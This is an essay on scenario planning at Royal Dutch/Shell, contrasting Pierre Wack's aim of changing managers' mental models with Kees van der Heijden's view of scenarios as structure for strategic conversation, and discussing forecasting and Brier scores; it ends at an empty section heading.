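# Scenarios as a way to change minds and structure conversation, not to predict

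## Scenarios, forecasts and mental models

Scenario planning prepares an organization for an uncertain future. A group writes several accounts of how the world around the organization could develop, and the people who run it think through what they would do in each. Governments and armed forces took up the practice in the 1950s, and companies followed. Its best-known practitioners worked at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, and two of them, Pierre Wack and Kees van der Heijden, gave unusual justifications for it. Wack wanted to change how managers saw the world, and van der Heijden wanted to give an organization a better conversation about its strategy. Neither offered scenarios as predictions, and a scenario could serve either purpose without coming true.

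### Three things called a scenario

A scenario is an account of one way the future could unfold, usually one of a small set. Unlike a list of assumptions, it has to show how one development causes the next. Shell's two scenarios from 1989 are typical. In "Global Mercantilism", regional interests clash, protectionism grows and governments manage trade through bilateral deals. In "Sustainable World", the environment dominates politics, and demand for clean fuels forces the oil industry to rebuild itself. Both summaries come from *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former member of Shell's scenario team and a former Shell executive, who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario work.

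Spaniol and Rowland (2018) conclude in *Defining scenario* that there is little confusion about what "scenario" means, although writers on the subject have complained of it for decades. They searched a library of texts going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, and counted the words in the 77 that offered a real definition. "Future" appears in 53 of the 77. The other recurring ideas are events outside the organization's control, plausibility, the form of a story, and belonging to a set of scenarios that differ in some way that matters. But Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on the tradition that descends from Shell, so the agreement they found may not extend much beyond it.

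Outside that tradition, people use the word "scenario" in other ways. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. Someone who asks what *will* happen wants a single account of the course the writer thinks most likely. Someone who asks what *can* happen wants a set of contrasting futures. Someone who asks how to reach a target wants a recommended path, such as the steps by which a city could halve its traffic in fifteen years. The paper acknowledges that early scenario writers would not have called a prediction a scenario, but it includes predictions because so many practitioners use the word that way.

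Best-guess stories, recommended paths and sets of contrasting futures need different tests. A best-guess story has failed if events go differently, while a recommended path is a bad one if its steps do not lead to the target or the target was not worth reaching. Contrasting futures contradict one another, so every set would fail if it were judged by whether all its scenarios came true. By the mid-1970s Shell's planners usually wrote three scenarios, and Wilkinson and Kupers report that managers were tempted to misread the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 the planners normally wrote two.

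### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast is a statement about the future that someone can score once the date arrives. It may be a number, a range, or a probability. Economists' published growth figures are forecasts, but "Oil will become expensive" is not, because it gives no date or price. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, the first of two articles explaining Shell's method, cites a forecast that failed. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Because the forecast gave a figure and a year, anyone could see that it was off by 3.9 percentage points.

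Many forecasts are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person expects an event on a scale from 0 (certain it will not happen) to 1 (certain it will). The number is subjective because it depends on what the person knows and how she weighs it, so two careful people can give different numbers for the same event.

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 0.7 probability of rain tomorrow scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. A person who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the weather.

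One dry day does not prove that a forecaster was wrong to give rain a probability of 0.7, since she allowed for a dry day three times in ten. To judge her, you need many forecasts and a check on her calibration, the match between her stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If she says 0.7 on ten days and it rains on seven, she is well calibrated, and her average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, where lower is better. If she had said 0.9 each time to sound surer, her average would have been 0.25, the same as that of someone who knows nothing and always says 0.5. The score therefore gives her a reason to state what she believes.

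Good calibration alone is a modest achievement. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, anybody can be perfectly calibrated by saying 0.7 every morning, but that forecast won't help a neighbor choose between Tuesday and Wednesday for a picnic. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the days apart, with probabilities closer to 1 before wet days and closer to 0 before dry ones.

All this depends on having outcomes to check forecasts against. A weather forecaster gets one every day, but someone forecasting the shape of the oil market in twenty years must wait twenty years for one, and will probably have retired by then.

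### Mental models

A mental model is the simplified picture of how the world works that a person uses to compare options and decide. A man who comes home to a cold house and wants it at 20 degrees might set the thermostat to 28 because he thinks the room will warm faster. He is treating the thermostat as a tap that lets more heat through the further it is turned. In an ordinary heating system, it is a switch that turns the boiler on below the set temperature and off above it, so the room warms no faster and then gets too hot. A more accurate thermometer would not help him, because his mistake is about how the thermostat works. While he thinks of it as a tap, he is also unlikely to think of the better option, a timer that starts the boiler an hour before he gets home.

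Wack thought managers were in the same position. He wrote that a manager facing a decision thinks up alternatives within her own model of the world, and that what colleagues later praise as good judgment is a match between that model and how things really work. Companies have such models too. During a sabbatical year in Japan, Wack found that Nippon Steel and the French producer Usinor saw the steel market differently. They had different priorities and behaved differently, and each was rational given its own view. In the memoir *Professor Kees van der Heijden*, his former assistant Bradfield (2021) recalls that van der Heijden also treated a company's business model as its mental model of why it succeeds, and had managers draw it as a loop of causes so that they could test it against each scenario.

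Forecasts also come out of mental models. A planner who has never considered that oil producers might prefer to leave their oil in the ground will not include that possibility in her calculations, however carefully she does them. Wack granted that forecasts are reasonably accurate more often than not. He thought this made them dangerous, since most assume that the future will resemble the present, and people learn to trust them in the years when it does.

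### From RAND to Shell

The scenario method began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn started telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Kahn was a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the American military. According to *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business, Leo Rosten, a writer Kahn knew from the film world, suggested calling the stories scenarios, a term Hollywood had by then replaced with "screenplay". Kahn reportedly liked the word because it emphasized making a story rather than forecasting.

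A similar practice developed in France at about the same time, around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, the Americans came to rate how likely their outcomes were, while the French focused on what *should* happen. Shell's planners knew both approaches but adopted neither. Their first requirement was that a scenario be plausible.

Shell had started with forecasts. In 1965 it introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system that planned the whole business, from the oil well to the filling station, six years ahead, with the first year in detail and the other five in outline. Wack later wrote that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". Six years was also too short because Shell's projects took so long to build. Also in 1965, the head of planning for exploration and production told Ted Newland, a company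 veteran, to think about the future. Shell then carried out studies of the year 2000, one of which concluded that the company's expansion could not simply continue and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers.

Shell next asked a dozen of its larger companies and divisions to look fifteen years ahead. Wack was then head of planning at the French company, and his team tried Kahn's approach. They combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the French government would open up its oil market, to get four scenarios. In 1971 Wack joined Newland in London. Shell ran scenarios as an experiment alongside the old system for a year, extended them in 1972, recommended them to the whole group in 1973 and then phased the old system out. The scenarios of those two years described an oil crisis before it happened, and they made the method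 famous. Wack led the division responsible for them until 1981, taught scenario planning at Harvard Business School in 1983 and 1984, and died in 1997.

Van der Heijden came to scenario work later. He had trained as an engineer at Delft, and Lang (2021), in *Kees van der Heijden, a personal reflection*, remembers him poring over system diagrams as if they were blueprints. He joined Shell in 1957 and, according to Powerbase's *Kees van der Heijden*, spent many years with its companies in Manila, Singapore and Curaçao, mostly in planning and economics. According to the history by Wilkinson and Kupers, he took over the scenario team in 1988, after a decade in which top management had largely ignored its work. Mind Tools, a management training site, credits him with overseeing Shell's scenario experiments in the 1960s and 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with that history. Wilkinson and Kupers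 give the better account because they draw on interviews. By 1991 he was teaching at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, where he was a professor until 2001.

He also co-founded Global Business Network, a consultancy that began in 1987 and brought Shell's approach to other organizations. Two other Shell planners, Peter Schwartz and Napier Collyns, helped start it. Schwartz's 1991 book and van der Heijden's *Scenarios: The Art of Strategic Conversation* (1996) became the standard introductions. One American government report estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed followed Shell's process or derived from it.

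The scenario method that spread differed somewhat from Shell's. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) criticizes the field because one technique, a two-by-two grid of uncertainties like the one in the French exercise, is so dominant that most practitioners do not know of the two dozen others. It names Wack as the grid's inventor. Wilkinson and Kupers reply that such grids were never central at Shell, and that people associate them with the company because Schwartz promoted them at Global Business Network. Wack's own article supports them. He used a grid in France, but judged that it produced only obvious strategies that conflicted with one another.

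The tradition that grew out of this work is called intuitive logics. A group sorts the forces behind change into those whose consequences are already settled and those that remain uncertain. The group then uses these forces to build a few plausible stories by reasoning about cause and effect, usually without probabilities. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still call intuitive logics the standard method in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*.

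Plausibility is an easy standard for scenarios to meet, and forecasters have long found it too easy. Robert Fildes reviewed van der Heijden's book when it was new, and when he returned to it a quarter of a century later in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting* (2022), he still found it unclear whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories. For an oil company, this doubt is partly about value for money. It is more serious for people who write scenarios about advanced AI, because the feared outcomes include irreversible catastrophes. A government deciding whether to halt a project may need to know how likely a catastrophe is as well as how it could happen. What must a scenario do if it need not come true, and is that enough when the danger is advanced AI?

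## Wack: scenarios succeed when managers see the world differently

By the mid-1980s most managers knew from experience that forecasts go wrong, and many companies responded by looking for better ones. Wack thought this was a mistake, because companies need forecasts most when a large shift makes their whole strategy obsolete, and even good forecasters would miss those shifts.

Wack took his evidence from short-term forecasting of the American economy, a field with as much talent and technique as any. Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had followed the best-known forecasters since 1970 and found that they did quite well for more than half of the period. They made large errors on four occasions when the economy changed course, missing the recession of the mid-1970s, the acceleration of inflation in 1978 and 1979, the strength of the recovery in 1980 and the depth of the recession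 in 1982. Wack also cites a 1978 forecast by a major oil company, which he calls well respected but doesn't name. The company gave a range for future world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it, so the company had underestimated its own uncertainty.

This evidence shows when forecasters erred, but not that nobody could have done better. A forecaster who expects more of the same can hardly make a large error until something changes, so large errors were always likely to fall at turning points. Wack also claimed that better techniques or hiring better forecasters would not solve the problem. He thought uncertainty had become permanent in business, and that planners should try to understand it rather than eliminate it.

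### Scenarios that led nowhere

Wack's own first attempt at Shell's London headquarters failed. In 1971 his team wrote four scenarios. The first continued the company's existing plans. In the second, OPEC's oil-exporting governments tripled their tax on each barrel when their agreement with the oil companies came up for renegotiation in 1975. In the third, the economy grew half as fast as in the first, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil.

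The scenarios covered a wide range of futures and each was consistent, but the executives who saw them found nothing in them to act on. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, a history that draws on Wack's papers, counts three scenarios rather than four but reports the same lack of response. Wack wrote that managers typically respond to such scenarios with "So what!" and that planners then give up, often blaming the managers for being unable to deal with uncertainty.

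He did not accept that excuse at Shell. Its managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling without knowing what they would find. But for those decisions they had geological theory, similar rock formations to compare and familiar ways of spreading the risk. The scenarios had given them raw uncertainty without any comparable way to judge it.

The planners then studied what each of the main players in the oil market wanted. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years, because the industry would find more oil there than it pumped. After that they would shrink, and the Iranian government would have good reason to stop expanding production and raise the price. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. Its oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, said in early 1972 that oil left in the ground would be more profitable than money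 in the bank. When the planners sorted the exporters by their reserves and their capacity to spend the income, they found none with plenty of both, so no country with enough oil to meet the expected growth in demand also had a strong reason to pump it.

Meanwhile, demand for imported oil was about to climb much faster. American oil production had peaked and gas production was levelling off. In Japan, where the economy was growing by 11 or 12% a year, demand for oil was rising by around 20% a year.

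Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for the future consequences of events that have already happened or almost certainly will. His favorite example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen also knows that the river will flood at Rishikesh, in the Himalayan foothills, within two days, and at Benares about a week after the rain. For Shell, the rain was the mismatch between how much oil the exporters wanted to sell and how much their customers expected to buy, and the flood would be the end of plentiful cheap oil.

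### Three miracles

In September 1972 the planners showed top management six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, a disruption of the oil supply coincided with the 1975 renegotiation. In one of its three scenarios private companies dealt with the shortage, in another governments took charge, and in the third nobody solved it and an energy crisis followed. In the B family, the world somehow had enough oil.

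The planners wrote the B family of scenarios because they doubted anyone would listen to the A family. People at Shell assumed the company should explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers and expand its markets. The B scenarios set out what would have to happen for this assumption to be right. In B1, ten years of low economic growth held demand down to the available supply. But a boom was already starting, and Wack thought no industrial country would put up with the unemployment that low growth would cause. In B2, oil producers behaved generously and consumers, with great foresight, cut their consumption at once. Wack admitted that his team could not rationally justify B2, but they included it because the worst outcome does not always happen.

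In B3, which the planners called the three-miracles scenario, so much oil came to market that little needed to change. The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but the scenario required success in all of them at once. Wack says only that the chance of this was very small. If there were three provinces, for example, and success in each were independent, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. With five provinces, it would be about 0.2%.

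These figures depend on the provinces being independent. If one improvement in drilling could open up every province, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of finding enough oil in all of them could be well above 2.7%, though never above the 30% chance for a single province.

The second miracle was political. Producing countries would willingly run down their reserves to suit their customers, and would bank the surplus income even as inflation reduced its value. The third was that nothing would go wrong. There would be no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand. The industry had always had spare capacity in earlier minor crises, but in B3 it had none.

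Managers who had planned for more tankers and refineries did not see that their plans depended on miracles. B3 laid out everything those plans required, so managers could judge for themselves how likely it was. Much of the geological miracle's persuasive force came from a subjective probability of 30%, supplied by colleagues whose estimates they had reason to trust. Without that estimate, Wack's team would have been asking managers to take its word for how unlikely the miracle was.

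The B family is an argument by elimination. A disruption can be avoided only if demand stays low, everyone cooperates, or supply is enormous. If none of these is believable, a disruption must be coming. The argument is good only if the planners listed every alternative and judged each one correctly.

It convinced Shell's top managers, who extended scenario planning to more of the company and decided to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Shell's larger refining and marketing companies had to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with B2 as a check. The planners also presented the scenarios to the next layer of managers in unusually long meetings, and thought they had won over a large share of them.

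Over the following months, the planners were shocked to find that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were acting on the scenarios. Wack does not explain how he arrived at this figure, so it is best read as the planners' own estimate. He compared studies of the future to a vacuum cleaner, which turns only about 40% of its energy into suction and the rest into heat and noise, and said the studies were even less efficient.

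### From documents to minds

Wack's team had at first tried to write scenarios that would not embarrass them when later compared with what happened, which is much the same aim as a forecaster's. Wack concluded that this was the wrong aim, and the team began trying to change what he called the microcosm, a manager's mental model of the world, as opposed to the macrocosm, the world itself. Unless the microcosm changed, managers would go on behaving as before, however good the scenarios were.

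Wack called this change reperception. A manager reperceives when her mental model shifts so that she sees facts and options she had missed or dismissed. In his second 1985 article, which Fosbrook quotes at length in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), Wack wrote that scenarios "explore for facts but they aim at perceptions". He said that when this works, the manager has a heartfelt "Aha" and reaches ideas that were previously beyond her, but that more often than not it fails.

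The 1973 scenarios were Wack's first deliberate attempt to change how managers saw the world. The planners dropped the B family. The boom had ruled out B1, B3 still depended on miracles, and B2 was ruled out because conversations with governments had persuaded the team that governments would react only after a crisis. The disruption, previously one of several possibilities, became part of the surprise-free scenario. Wack drew the future as a river, with Shell as a canoeist who could hear white water around the bend. Beyond the rapids lay a new habitat in which Shell would have to learn to live. The main scenarios differed in whether governments would leave the response to the market or direct it themselves.

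Many executives were still reluctant to stop expanding during a boom, so the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. Shell typically needed 5 years to bring a new facility into service and 15 to pay it off. The phantom scenarios let managers measure regret, meaning how much worse off Shell would be for having prepared too soon.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new refinery would lose $60 million if the shock came at once, lose $40 million if it came in 5 years, just as the refinery opened, and earn $50 million if it came in 15. A company that built it would regret the loss in either of the first two cases. A company that didn't build would regret only the missed $50 million in the third. The comparison shows managers what each mistake would cost, but not how much weight the 15-year delay deserves. The planners had already made up their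 minds about that, and Wack described both phantoms as illusions.

The planners also tailored their message to each part of the company. They told exploration and production managers that they would soon lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and marketers that their industry would soon become a low-growth one. Because nobody knew when the shock would come, the planners simulated it before, during and after an economic downturn. Wack says the simulations led Shell to prepare for a far more serious decline than it would otherwise have expected.

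### How the method works

Wack did not number the stages of his method, but his account of these two years contains five.

1. The planners find out what worries the managers most. Wack wrote that when Shell's managers ignored later scenarios, it was always because the planners had not responded to their deepest concerns. According to Fosbrook, interviews often began with an open question: if the interviewer were a wizard, what would the executive want to know about the future?
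2. They work out what must be true for the managers' present view to hold. For the view that supply and demand would go on growing together, the answer was the three miracles.
3. They show that these conditions will not be met, so that the managers can no longer rely on the old view. Wack spoke of destroying it, and said that his team had been at the job for several years.
4. They supply material for a new view. In 1973 this included the interests of the producing governments and the slow development of other fuels, none of which could be ready before the 1980s. It also included a peculiarity of oil. For some years a higher price would bring less of it to market, because exporters who already had more income than they could use would have reason to pump less.
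5. The managers build the new view themselves, taking whatever they think relevant to their own part of the business. Wack called this the most important job of all, and said that it belonged to the managers and not the planners.

In the early 1980s Wack decided that even this was not enough. He explained his later thinking in "The Gentle Art of Re-Perceiving", a paper dated December 1984 that he never published in its original form. One of its themes, Fosbrook reports, is that increasingly sophisticated mathematical planning had made it very hard for managers to notice change. Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons later went through Wack's papers, and the blog Futurescreening (2015) summarizes their findings. Wack did not consider moving one variable, such as demand, up or down to be a scenario, because in the real world at least one other thing always moves with it. He also thought that scenarios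 must lead managers to new options, and that a set of scenarios was only a step towards a decision.

The paper includes a diagram of this longer process. Kleiner writes in his strategy+business profile that it requires a company to examine its own intentions, advantages over competitors and strategic options as closely as the outside world. Shell held workshops based on the process but could not make them a lasting practice.

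Wack repeated the second and third steps after he left Shell, as a consultant to the South African mining company Anglo American. He found that South Africans felt blessed with a geological miracle, their gold and diamonds. He told them the miracle was really a human one, because people worked in horrible conditions for very low wages. He said it would not last, and that when it ended they would be the highest-cost producer. The executives took this as a prediction that apartheid would end, and they wanted to hear more.

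### The prediction underneath

Writers on Wack usually insist that he was not trying to predict the future. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* states flatly that he never aimed to do so, although its title credits Shell with anticipating the crisis.

Wack's own account, however, includes what is very nearly a forecast with a probability close to 1. He wrote that the A family had emerged in 1972 as the most likely outcome, and by 1973 he regarded the disruption as predetermined. Whatever else happened, he expected prices to rise rapidly in the 1970s and producers to hold back oil for political reasons. He left open how soon this would happen, how high prices would go and how the various players would react, but he wrote that his team "knew it would happen". Anyone could have checked these claims in 1980, although "rapidly" leaves some room for argument. The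 timing was less accurate, since the A scenarios placed the disruption in 1975 and the embargo came in October 1973.

Burt (2010), in a paper that returns to "The Gentle Art of Re-Perceiving", similarly interprets Wack as saying that companies should base their plans on the more predictable parts of the business environment, because otherwise they would be planning on a best guess. So a set of Wack's scenarios combines a firm claim about what is coming with several open questions about its consequences.

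Wack could hardly have left out the firm claim that the old world would end. If the planners had said only that it might, managers could have kept their old view as one of the possibilities and gone on ordering tankers. The 1971 scenarios, which made no such claim, had changed nothing.

Kleiner had a similar experience with an internet service provider during the dot-com boom. He and the company's staff wrote four scenarios, three of them about easy success. In the fourth, "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. He couldn't get the group to take Gruel seriously, and the company did not survive. He later wrote that if he had paid more attention to his clients' mental maps, he might have had the confidence to tell them that Gruel was predetermined. But he wrote this after the crash, and before it his clients could not easily have told whether a consultant who called a scenario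 predetermined was right or merely confident.

### If the planner is wrong

Wack named two developments that could have delayed the oil shock. Explorers might find reserves as large as the Middle East's in a country able to spend the income, or the consuming countries might seize control of the producers. He ruled out both. If explorers had made such a discovery in 1974, Shell's competitors would have filled the refineries and tankers that Shell had turned down. Shell's managers would still have had the same "Aha", and they could not have told from the experience that they had replaced a roughly correct view with a mistaken one.

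Some of the planners' methods of persuasion would have worked just as well for a false view, because they did nothing to show executives whether a claim about oil was correct. Turnbull describes a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, in the south of France, where Wack and Newland decided to frustrate Shell's senior executives for four or five days, hoping to sway their subconscious minds as the tension grew. Turnbull calls this brainwashing and places it before the September 1972 presentation. Fosbrook dates a retreat at Lurs to May 1974, which would be too late to have influenced either the 1972 or the 1973 scenarios.

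Planners may also have interests of their own. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, argues from Shell's scenario archives that the company used scenarios to convince its own managers, Western governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. The warnings to governments are consistent with this argument. Shell's planners urged policies to save energy. According to Turnbull, Shell wanted its customers to buy less oil because this would weaken the threat of nationalization. The advice may have been sound, but a government that changed its view because of it also helped Shell.

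Wack's articles provide material for a reply. He wrote that scenarios help managers when they both rest on a sound analysis of reality and change how managers think the world works. He took good judgment to mean having a mental model that fits the world, so by his standard a persuasive planner who leaves a manager with a less accurate model has failed. He also warned planners to be careful about what they called predetermined. He thought errors in studies of the future usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning, and he quoted Paul Valéry's remark that a badly observed fact does more harm than a bad argument.

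The best point in this reply is that the planner has to show his evidence. When Wack called the disruption predetermined, he could point to reserves, government budgets and import figures, and a manager who doubted him could check them. An exploration manager who thought 30% was too low could say so. The managers also did the rebuilding themselves, and Wack accepted that people with a long record of good decisions might find nothing useful in what he offered.

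This safeguard is real but limited. The flow of Saudi oil was less certain than the flow of water down the Ganges, because the government could have chosen to pump more. Yamani's remark supported Wack's reading of that government, but a minister can change his mind or lose his job. The managers' freedom to choose was also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the planners had spent years attacking the old view and had selected the material for the new one. The phantom scenarios covered only a shock that came late, and Shell had dropped the scenarios in which it never came.

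Wack wrote that the embargo soon convinced any managers who still had doubts, and that his team did not appreciate the power of scenarios until then. But the embargo would have changed many minds at Shell even if nobody there had written a scenario. It was much clearer evidence for the planners' diagnosis than for their method, and historians still dispute how much the company gained from using scenarios.

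Shell's planners made another firm prediction in the early 1980s, when oil traders assumed that prices would keep rising. The planners said OPEC's unity would break down and the price would collapse. In 1982 Newland recited "Humpty Dumpty" to the managing directors to make the point, and over the next three years the price fell. Two correct predictions about oil are impressive, though people are more likely to retell correct predictions than wrong ones.

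Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, judge that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less farsighted than the early ones, had far more impact because senior leaders took more ownership of them. If they are right, scenarios can gain influence while losing foresight, and a company that counts only how many managers changed their minds would record this as an improvement.

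## Van der Heijden: scenarios give structure to an organization's conversation

Wack tried to change the minds of individual managers. Van der Heijden paid more attention to the conversations between them, because he thought an organization forms its strategy mostly by talking. He called this ongoing talk the strategic conversation. It includes board meetings, budget reviews, and informal talk in corridors and over lunch. In his view, a scenario exercise succeeds if people afterwards discuss strategy better, with more possibilities in mind and a common language for them.

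Van der Heijden's *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process* (1997) introduced the problem with a scene from the film *Lawrence of Arabia*. Two men at a desert well watch a speck on the horizon grow into a rider. They try to work out who he is, and by the time they know, he has shot one of them dead. Van der Heijden thought people who are used to predicting often get stuck like this. At some point more guessing about the rider stops being useful, and it is better to ask what they would do if he turned out to be hostile, and what that means they should do now.

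### Strategy as learning

Van der Heijden built on the work of his colleague Arie de Geus, who ran corporate planning at Shell in the 1980s. De Geus published "Planning as Learning" in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1988 and repeated the argument in his *Stockton Lecture* (1990). He divided a company's decision into four steps: managers receive a signal from outside, fit it into their picture of the world, draw conclusions and act. He noticed that psychologists define learning by much the same steps, and concluded that making a decision is a kind of learning. According to *Learning as the Essence of Decision-Taking Processes*, a page on his website, many of his colleagues doubted that the verb "to learn" applied to decisions at the top of such a sophisticated company.

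If decisions are a kind of learning, a company can try to learn faster. For large changes, such as closing a factory, de Geus measured gaps of 18 months between signal and action, and sometimes five years or more. He also thought it was dangerous for managers to learn by experimenting on the real company. No airline would let a pilot learn to fly a 747 that way. He wanted management teams to have something like a flight simulator, where they could try extreme situations before they had to make decisions. He reported that this made the process three times as fast, but gave no details of the comparison.

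His best example dates from 1985, when oil cost $28 a barrel and the price was rising. Shell's planners asked top managers to imagine that it was April 1986 and the price had dropped to $16. De Geus recalls in The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* that this was "the end of the world to oil people". The planners asked what governments, competitors and Shell would do, not whether the drop would happen. Shell then put 150 engineers to work on a cheaper oil platform. By April 1986 the price was down to $10, and Shell announced two new fields in the North Sea while other companies announced layoffs.

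De Geus is describing a success of his own department, but he also cites the energy consultant Daniel Yergin, who told him that oil company boards had often worried about a price collapse during 1985. They discussed at length whether the price would fall, but Yergin knew of no company that had asked what it would do if it did. So at least some of Shell's rivals had seen the danger without working out a response.

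Van der Heijden thought the textbook approach to strategy wrongly assumed that every strategic question has one best answer and that people think before they act. He rejected the first assumption because calculating a best answer requires probabilities, which he thought nobody could supply for unique events. He disputed the second by citing Henry Mintzberg and James Brian Quinn, who had watched executives at work. Mintzberg found that executives preferred talking over reading and small steps over grand designs, and Quinn found that a company rarely has its full strategy written down in one place.

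Van der Heijden described strategy-making as a loop rather than a single decision. People have experiences, reflect on them, form a theory and act on it, which leads to new experiences. The strategy is the pattern their actions form as they go round the loop. He compared a manager to an aircraft designer who tests a model in a wind tunnel, improves it and tests it again. The designer keeps the tunnel available even when the full-size prototype is ready, because the design may still need to change.

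The comparison works best for strategies that a company can change cheaply. A half-built refinery is hard to revise, so a company that has started one has made something close to a single decision, and what it learns afterwards may come too late to help. Van der Heijden would have told it to look for a way to build in stages, which is good advice when the project can be divided that way.

He still saw some use for forecasting. By 2000 he was describing scenario building partly as a way to turn a vague worry into clear research questions for analysts and forecasters to work on. The planner would alternate between intuition and analysis, and use several scenarios for whatever remained indeterminate.

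### From puzzles to stories

The process begins with interviews. *Strategy Reviews as Learning*, an essay on de Geus's website, describes how a consultancy unit that van der Heijden set up inside Shell conducted them. Two interviewers saw each person in private and promised anonymity. They usually interviewed 15 to 25 people and asked seven questions, starting with what the person would ask the oracle of Delphi if allowed three questions. They also asked what might keep the person awake at night, which competitor's business the person would most like to run, and how the person would like to be remembered. By about the twelfth interview, the consultants had usually heard every item on the organization's real agenda, which seldom matched the agenda in the management team's meeting papers.

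The interviews also brought out beliefs that nobody questioned. People at Shell regularly told the consultants that the company was only good at big business, and that big business needed all of management's scarce time. Together these beliefs ruled out any new business that would have to start small. Shell might still have decided to stay with oil, but it had never considered whether it should.

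Van der Heijden thought the most useful answers came when people felt puzzled or insecure. A manager who says "I don't understand today's teenagers" has noticed something that doesn't fit with the rest of what she knows. He called such knowledge tacit, meaning that she has observations and feels that they matter but can't yet say what they mean. Codified knowledge is what she can already state and use in an argument.

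Van der Heijden drew on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky to explain how people link isolated insights to knowledge they have already organized. He called this linking "scaffolding", a term he also credited to Vygotsky. Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development" is the range of things a child cannot yet work out alone but can quickly grasp with a few suggestions from a teacher. In a scenario workshop, the group does the teacher's job. For example, one person's hunch about teenagers and another's sales figures can each help explain the other.

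This explains why he thought the useful range for scenarios is narrow. A scenario made only of codified knowledge repeats what everyone knows, while one too far from anything the group has noticed seems like science fiction. A story between these extremes can connect scattered observations, and making it coherent brings out more of them. For example, if a conflict seems likely but the story has to end in peace, someone must explain how the people involved avoided the conflict, and may find she knows more about this than she had realized.

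The facilitator still has to supply some things the group lacks. Bradfield describes a port and cargo company whose managers never mentioned 3D printing in their interviews, although the press had widely covered its likely effects on shipping and a famous 3D-printed building stood less than three miles from their office. The interviews were useful here because an outsider noticed this omission, and 3D printing became a central part of one of the scenarios. Van der Heijden's method included such outsiders, whom he called "remarkable people", a term he took from Wack. He wanted people who knew a lot about subjects the group understood only in fragments.

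### Memories of the future

A finished scenario is meant to keep influencing what people notice after the workshop ends. Van der Heijden and de Geus both drew on the Swedish neurobiologist David Ingvar, who proposed that the brain constantly makes and stores plans for the coming minutes, days and years. Ingvar called these stored plans "memories of the future" and suggested that the brain uses them as a filter, letting in information that matches one of them and screening out most of the rest.

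De Geus illustrates this with a Frenchman driving through London's morning traffic when the radio mentions a walkout at Dover. Most drivers would not notice the item, but he does, because he plans to catch a ferry there that evening. De Geus argues that a company with only one plan is like a driver who has thought about only one journey. Managers who have worked through several futures will recognize the early signs of more of them.

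The Frenchman's case is believable, but de Geus went further and said that people will not perceive a signal at all unless it relates to a future they have already worked out. His own story about 1985 is evidence against this, since board members at other oil companies did notice that the price might collapse. Rehearsal seems to have helped Shell mainly by giving it a prepared response. Ingvar's theory is also about individual brains, and de Geus himself called the part about filtering a hypothesis. If the filter does work as he described, managers who have rehearsed three futures will be quick to see signs of those three, perhaps including some that are not there, but no quicker to see signs of a fourth.

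### Opening up and closing down

Van der Heijden thought that organizations tend to drift into either groupthink or fragmentation, and that each reinforces itself. When people work very closely together, they come to think alike, so they make similar plans and have similar experiences, which makes them think still more alike, until nobody listens to an unusual idea. Fragmentation happens when people have too little to do with one another. Each person learns from their own experience and plans without regard to the others, so their views grow further apart.

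Most management training encourages better communication, which helps with fragmentation but can make groupthink worse. Scenario work is meant to help with both because it has two phases. In the first, the group collects as many views as it can, brings in outsiders and puts off conclusions. In the second, it builds a few stories that incorporate the different views. A manager who expects tighter regulation and one who expects free markets can then each see the conditions under which the other would be right, without having to fight until one of them wins.

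This is a clever way to preserve a minority view, and it makes voicing one easier. But it works by setting aside the question of who is right. If one manager has good evidence for tighter regulation and the other has only a hunch, each may still get a story. Van der Heijden also saw a tension between the two phases, because an organization needs a variety of views to notice change but agreement to act on it. In 2000 he called this a fundamental dilemma of organizational learning.

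People also differ in how well they tolerate the first phase. In *Openness Disposition* (2017), Burt, Mackay and colleagues, including van der Heijden, followed scenario work at the Dutch company ProRail over time. They distinguish people who tend to keep uncertainty open from those who look for closure and simplicity, and argue that this difference affects how much participants benefit.

### Meetings and corridors

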